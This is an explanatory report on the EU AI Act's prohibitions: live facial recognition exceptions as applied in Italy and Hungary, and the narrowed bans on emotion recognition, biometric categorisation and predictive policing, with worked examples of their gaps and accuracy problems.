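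Douwe Korff, a professor of international law, doubted that the Act's notification requirement provides effective oversight, according to Biometric Update's *EU reaches deal on technical details of AI Act*. The police must notify the supervisory authorities of each use, but the Act does not say that they must do so when they request authorisation. The authorities may therefore hear of a search only after it has ended, and the notification need not contain sensitive operational data.

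The main reply is that the Act does not authorise any police force to use the technology. Without a national law, live identification remains banned, even to find a kidnapped child. According to Biometric Update's *All eyes on AI Act exemptions*, Irina Orssich of the AI Office said countries can adopt stricter rules but cannot renegotiate the Act. The Future of Privacy Forum describes the three exceptions as narrow. Before 2024, governments could already have tried to legalise live identification without a fixed list of purposes, subject to data protection law and fundamental rights.

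This reply answers the claim that the Act legalised the technology, but it does not fully answer the comparison with a guidebook. A government that wants live facial recognition now has a list of purposes that EU law accepts and a procedure to copy. Whether this encourages or restrains governments depends on what they would have done without the Act, and there is some evidence of both in Italy.

### Italy's enabling law

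Italy's data protection authority had blocked live facial recognition before the AI Act existed. Statewatch's *Italy* reports that in April 2021 the authority found no legal basis for SARI Real Time, a system the interior ministry had bought for use in migration and public order. Another system ran at Rome's Olympic Stadium from 2021 to 2025 and took seven photographs of each person who entered. IrpiMedia reports that the authority got that system suspended in May 2025.

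The government then set out to provide the missing legal basis. Its draft decree, the Camera dei Deputati's *Schema di decreto legislativo recante adeguamento della normativa nazionale* (2026), reached parliament on 24 June 2026. Il Sole 24 Ore's *Facial recognition* describes the decree's two main parts. Article 8 allowed live identification before a crime if a public prosecutor agreed, for up to fifteen days with possible extensions. Article 10 allowed the police to store biometric data from places such as stadiums for seven days and search it if someone committed a crime.

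The second part drew most of the criticism. *EU warns Italy over facial recognition* (Magenta, 2026) reports that the data protection authority wanted the text to state that analysis could begin only after a crime, and thought the decree defined the places too broadly. Benifei said the decree risked allowing the mass collection of biometric data and announced a question to the Commission. On 30 July a Commission spokesperson repeated that live identification in public spaces was banned, with limited exceptions, but declined to judge the Italian decree in advance.

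Who should authorise a live search was equally contentious. A committee of the lower house first proposed the judge for preliminary investigations, then changed this to "competent magistrate", a term that in Italy includes prosecutors. *IA, riconoscimento facciale, la Camera* (Cinelli, 2026) reports that the opposition walked out before the vote. The choice matters because a prosecutor leading an investigation has an interest in the search going ahead. In 2021 the EU's Court of Justice ruled in an Estonian case that such a prosecutor could not authorise access to phone data, although that case concerned a different law.

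The government approved the decree on 4 August with several changes. il Giornale's *Via libera del governo al decreto sul riconoscimento facciale* (2026) reports that the police can keep images for seven days but cannot process them biometrically until someone has committed an offence. They may then use facial recognition only to confirm the identity of an existing suspect. Sky TG24's *Riconoscimento facciale, il governo approva il decreto. Cosa cambia* (2026) describes a double check by a prosecutor and a judge. However, the deputy justice minister said their different roles depend partly on urgency, so they may not both have to approve every search.

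Italy had switched on live facial recognition by 1 October, according to *Italy switches on real-time facial recognition as EU calculates risk* (McConvey, 2026). The critics were therefore right that a government would use the exceptions to introduce a technology its own regulator had stopped. But the Act also gave the Commission and the Italian opposition a standard to hold the government to, and the final decree was stricter than the draft.

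### Hungary and the Pride marches

In March 2025 Hungary's parliament changed the law to let the police ban demonstrations that show or promote homosexuality or gender transition to minors. According to eucrim's *Hungary*, people who attend a banned demonstration can be fined up to 500 euros, and the authorities can use facial recognition against anyone suspected of a petty offence.

Benifei called the plan illegal and told Euronews (2025) that Hungary would be "the first big test" of the Act. The illegality is hard to dispute if the police identify marchers live, because attending a banned march has nothing to do with missing people or terrorism and is not on the Act's list of serious offences. But a Commission spokesperson said the plan's legality would depend on whether the police used live or retrospective identification, according to Biometric Update's *Hungary called out for plan to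 use facial recognition for LGBTQ surveillance*.

EDRi's *Legal analysis* argues that the Hungarian laws breach the ban on live identification. *Civil society urges the European Commission to uphold the AI Act*, from ECNL, a centre for non-profit law, warned before a Pride march in Pécs in October 2025 that the police could film marchers, identify them automatically in real time and investigate them on the spot. It said the police were "likely" to use the technology there, but that does not show that they did. Proof of a live search would probably have to come from police records showing when officers took each picture and when they ran it through the database.

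ECNL and two other groups asked the Commission to open infringement proceedings, through which it can take a member state to the Court of Justice. EFF, an American digital rights group, complained that the Commission had not replied to a call for interim measures. The news site TrueQueer later quoted the Commission as saying it was "assessing the reply" from the Hungarian authorities. The Commission does not appear to have opened a case over facial recognition by early December 2026.

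There is little case law elsewhere either. *Real-life application of AI Actu in practice*, from the Czech law firm behind Dostupný advokát, describes a "first decision" on biometric identification, but no court appears to have ruled on how long a delay must be before a search stops being live. National authorities have been able to enforce the ban since August 2026, but in Hungary this would mean one public body acting against another. A marcher who is fined could also challenge the fine in a Hungarian court, which could ask the Court of Justice when a search counts as live.

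## Emotion recognition, biometric categorisation and predictive policing

Three of the bans that Parliament added in 2023 concern software that infers what people feel, which group they belong to, or whether they will commit a crime. All three survived the trilogue in narrower form, and much of what Parliament gave up would have restricted the police.

### Emotion recognition

Parliament wanted to ban AI systems that infer people's emotions in policing, border management, workplaces and education, without exceptions. The final ban covers only workplaces and education, and it exempts systems intended for medical or safety reasons. Police may therefore still use software that judges whether a suspect's answers are credible from facial "micro-expressions". The European Commission's online service desk for the AI Act lists such software as high-risk, but the high-risk rules will not apply until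 December 2027. Border authorities may also still use similar software. *EU law and emotion data* (Häuselmann and Fosch-Villaronga, 2023) describes iBorderCtrl, an EU-funded research project whose software looked for signs of lying in travellers' small gestures.

One reason for the ban is that the science behind emotion recognition is weak. The European Parliament argued that no fixed set of movements reliably accompanies an emotion, that the same movement can accompany several emotions, and that culture and context affect how people express them. This argument closely follows *Emotional Expressions Reconsidered* (2019), in which the psychologist Lisa Feldman Barrett and four colleagues reviewed more than 1,000 studies. They found that people scowl only about 30% of the time when angry, and also scowl for other reasons, such as concentration.

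Suppose an office worker is angry 5% of the time, and scowls 30% of the time when angry and 5% of the time otherwise. In 1,000 moments on camera, the worker will be angry in 50 and scowl in 15 of those, and will also scowl in about 48 of the other 950. Software that labels every scowl as anger would be wrong in about three-quarters of the moments it labels, and it would miss 35 of the 50 angry moments.

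The review leaves open the possibility that faces carry some information about emotions. *Governing Mental-State Inference* (Horiuchi, 2026) says that facial movements sometimes accompany emotions but are not reliable enough to diagnose them. Software that also used voice, pulse and context might do better. But employees and pupils would still be in a weak position to refuse it, which is the other reason for the ban. An accurate system could even do them more harm, for example by showing a manager which employees despise him.

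Both reasons apply at least as strongly to the police. García Majado, in *Prohibited AI Practices under the EU AI Act*, finds it hard to see why unreliability should matter only at work and in school, when the imbalance of power is greater in policing and migration. Häuselmann and Fosch-Villaronga add that border checks may already be more stressful for minorities, so software that looks for nervousness could single them out. The high-risk rules will require human oversight, but an officer supervising the software cannot make its readings accurate when faces do not reliably show what people feel.

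Within workplaces and schools, the European Commission interprets the ban broadly and the exceptions narrowly. Its guidelines also cover job applicants, and they settle several cases that look alike:

| Use | Banned? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A call centre tracks anger in its employees' voices | Yes | The employees are at work |
| A call centre tracks anger in its customers' voices | No | The customers are not |
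| Employees use the software for their own training | No | Allowed if the results cannot affect their assessment or promotion |
| An employer screens staff for burnout or depression | Yes | General wellbeing does not count as a medical reason |
| An employer monitors stress in people who handle dangerous chemicals | No | Safety, provided the employer does not use the data to judge performance |
| A broadcaster counts how often a newsreader smiles | No | A smile is an expression; concluding that the newsreader is happy would be emotion recognition |

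The two call-centre cases are harder to separate in practice, because every call contains both voices. The guidelines discuss a similar problem with cameras used to detect aggression at a football stadium, which inevitably also film the security staff. Such a system stays outside the ban because the staff are not its target, but the operator must try to avoid screening them and ensure that it does not harm them. A call centre could presumably rely on the same reasoning if it analysed only the customer's side of the call. It might then rank its employees by how angry their customers became. The ban does not clearly prevent this, even though the employees bear the consequences, because the software infers only the customers' emotions.

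The ban has a larger gap for written text. The Commission reads it as excluding software that infers emotions from what people write, because the content of a text is not biometric data, but as covering software that infers them from how people type. On this reading, Article 5 prohibits an employer from using software to infer a worker's anger from the rhythm of her keystrokes, but not from her chat messages. The Commission takes the biometric limit from the Act's definition of an "emotion recognition system", but the ban does not use that term. It refers only to "AI systems to infer emotions", so the Court of Justice could decide otherwise.

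Horiuchi argues that rules tied to one type of data give companies a reason to switch to another. A job applicant whom software labels emotionally unstable faces the same decision whether the label came from a sensor or from old posts. Text is not necessarily more reliable, either. Horiuchi cites a study by Peters and Matz in which GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 estimated people's personality traits from their Facebook posts. The estimates had an average correlation of 0.29 with the people's own reports, so the two shared only about 8% of their variation (0.29 squared). The study gives little reason to exempt text on grounds of accuracy, although it tested personality rather than emotion and today's models are far stronger.

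### Biometric categorisation

The European Parliament wanted to ban systems that sort people by any "sensitive or protected" attribute, except in approved therapy with consent. It named race and ethnic origin, religion, disability, gender and gender identity, sexual and political orientation, and migration or citizenship status. It also included every other ground of discrimination in the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights, such as age. The final law covers only race, political opinions, trade union membership, religious or philosophical beliefs, sex life and sexual orientation.

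The ban therefore no longer covers gender, gender identity, disability, age or migration status. It also no longer mentions ethnic origin separately, so protection on that ground depends on how broadly the courts read "race". A billboard that guesses a passer-by's sex to choose an advertisement does not breach this ban, and neither does software that claims to recognise transgender people by their faces. The Act instead treats sorting people by protected attributes outside the closed list as high-risk.

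The final law also covers only systems that categorise people individually, and it exempts features that are a technically necessary part of another commercial service. This exemption covers tools such as a filter that lets shoppers see how glasses would look on them, but not a social network that guesses its users' politics from their photographs to send them targeted messages. The European Commission notes that political advertising can work without such guesses.

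Accuracy matters less for biometric categorisation than for emotion recognition, because the case for the ban rests on dignity and discrimination. Software that accurately detected sexual orientation would expose people who had chosen to keep it private, while inaccurate software would mislabel others, who might still suffer for it. The Commission therefore applies the ban to systems that merely claim to deduce someone's religion from a face or a tattoo.

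The main objection is that a ban on such labels can make discrimination harder to find. In the earlier example of railway station cameras, the system was six times as likely to flag members of a minority by mistake. Nobody could discover this without knowing which faces belonged to the minority. The final law therefore exempts the labelling and filtering of lawfully acquired biometric datasets. Parliament's ban had no such exemption, although checks for discrimination would benefit the people the ban was meant to protect.

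The same sentence of the law also exempts "categorising of biometric data in the area of law enforcement", which can be read in two ways. If this phrase stands alone, the police may infer the race of anyone they film. If the words before it also limit it, they may categorise only data in a lawfully acquired dataset.

Vernie and Grabmair (2026), in *By Their Fruits You Will Know Them*, came across this ambiguity when they had nine AI models turn Article 5 into decision trees. They compared the trees on an invented company that sells police forces software for inferring race from face shape. The product was illegal under four of the trees and legal under another four, while the ninth did not contain the disputed point. The models were given the article without its recitals, so the even split is good evidence that the wording is unclear but little help in predicting which reading a court would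 choose.

The relevant recital supports the stricter reading. It applies the lawful-acquisition condition to categorisation as well as labelling and filtering, and gives the example of sorting pictures by hair or eye colour. The European Commission likewise treats police work as one use of a single exemption. According to Vernie and Grabmair, the campaign group AlgorithmWatch argues for a narrower exemption than the Commission's.

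Suppose a police force wants software to pick out Black people in live footage of a crowd. On the stricter reading this is probably illegal, because live footage is not an existing dataset. But under the guidelines, sorting people by skin colour does not count as inferring their race, so the force could ask for people with dark skin instead and get almost the same result. Its main legal obstacle would then be the EU's data protection law for the police, which forbids profiling that leads to discrimination. The ban also does not cover clothes and accessories, so it does not stop a camera from picking out women in headscarves, even though it prohibits guessing a woman's religion from her face.

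### Predictive policing

Parliament's proposed ban would have covered risk assessments of individuals and groups, and predictions of criminal and administrative offences. It applied to systems that used profiling, personality traits, a person's location or past criminal behaviour. The final law bans only systems that predict whether an individual will commit a criminal offence "based solely on" profiling or an assessment of personality traits and characteristics. It also exempts systems that support a human assessment already based on objective and verifiable facts directly linked to a crime. The Future of Privacy Forum stresses that the law does not ban crime prediction as such. García Majado calls the result a watered-down version of Parliament's proposal and says this was to be expected because several member states already used such tools.

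Removing administrative offences narrowed the ban more than it may seem. The European Commission gives the example of a tax authority that profiles taxpayers by dual nationality, place of birth and number of children to find possible criminals. This normally breaches the ban. The ban would not apply if the authority used AI only to look for irregularities in an administrative investigation, even if the investigation later found evidence of a crime. Parliament's version of the ban had expressly included systems that predict fraud.

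Much depends on the word "solely". Suppose that the police use software to estimate whether a particular man will commit a violent crime. The Commission's explanations lead to these results:

| What the software takes into account | Result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| His age, nationality, address, car and marital status | Banned | The score rests on profiling alone |
| The same details and the crime rate in his street | Banned in principle | The location has become part of his profile |
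| The same details and one trivial extra fact | Probably banned | Other elements must be "real, substantial and meaningful" |
| The same details and verified messages in which he tries to buy guns, to help officers who already suspect him | High-risk | Objective facts link him to a crime |
| His record and background, after an arrest, to estimate whether he will reoffend | High-risk | The Commission regards his detention as resting on such facts |

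In the first case, the police could not make the system legal simply by having an officer approve each score, because the facts have to exist before the software supports the officer's assessment. The last case is more questionable, because the European Commission accepts reoffending scores for young suspects whom the police have just detained, and an arrest can be a mistake. By contrast, under its guidelines, a system that rates children as dangerous because of a sibling's or friend's score is likely to breach the ban.

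Maps of likely crime locations fall outside the ban because they assess places. A map might show that burglaries are likely in a certain neighbourhood on Friday evening without naming anyone who might commit them. The Commission also leaves such maps off the high-risk list, as long as they do not profile individuals, so the Act's requirements on data quality and human oversight do not apply to them either. Parliament's references to groups and their past criminal behaviour would arguably have covered at least some of these maps.

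People who live in these neighbourhoods can still feel the effects. Suppose that two districts each have 100 drug offences a month, but the police record 10 in one and 20 in the other, where they patrol more. Software trained on those records will rate the second district as having twice as many drug offences and recommend even more patrols there. The problem is smaller for crimes such as burglary, which victims usually report however much the police patrol.

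Aaron Sankin and Surya Mattu's *Predictive Policing Software Terrible at Predicting Crimes* (2023), an investigation for the American news site The Markup, compared 23,631 predictions that the company Geolitica had made for the police in Plainfield, New Jersey, with the crimes later reported. Fewer than 100 matched, a success rate below 0.5%. Each prediction covered one type of crime in a small area during a single shift, so even useful software would usually be wrong. Comparing the software with experienced officers choosing where to patrol would be a fairer test, but a success rate this low gives the police little to act on.

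In 2022 the EU's Court of Justice ruled on software that checks air passengers' data for possible links to terrorism and serious crime. It noted that human reviewers had rejected at least five out of six of the software's matches in 2018 and 2019. The court required officials to review each match individually using objective criteria, and the European Commission suggests that the same standard may help to define a proper human assessment under the AI Act.

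In the best-known evaluation of reoffending scores, ProPublica's *Machine Bias* (2016), Julia Angwin and colleagues followed more than 7,000 people arrested in Broward County, Florida, whom a program called COMPAS had scored. Among those who did not reoffend within two years, the program had rated about 45% of Black defendants and 23% of white defendants as higher-risk. The program's maker replied that a given score meant much the same likelihood of reoffending in both groups. Both findings can be correct because the two groups' recorded reoffending rates differed. The final law would probably allow a similar program, since it scores people after an arrest, whereas Parliament's ban covered reoffending and past criminal behaviour.

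Fair Trials, a criminal justice campaign group, wanted to ban predictive systems altogether. It argues that police records show whom the police have chosen to stop and arrest, so software trained on them repeats old discrimination while appearing objective. Acting on its predictions also undermines the presumption of innocence, because people come under suspicion for something they have not done.

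The police case for prediction starts from the fact that there are too few officers to be everywhere. The Commission accepts that prediction can help them act before a crime takes place. Some decisions also require a forecast, with or without software. A judge deciding on bail has to consider whether the defendant will offend again, and the police have to decide which victims of domestic violence most urgently need protection. Judges and officers have prejudices too, and it is easier to test a program on thousands of past cases than a person's intuition.

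This argument is strong when the authorities must make a decision about someone anyway, provided that they test the program and publish the results. It is much weaker when the police use software to search the population for future offenders, because the prediction creates the suspicion. The final ban roughly follows this distinction for individuals, but it does not protect the residents of a district marked as dangerous on a map. Officers may stop them more often even though no system has scored them.
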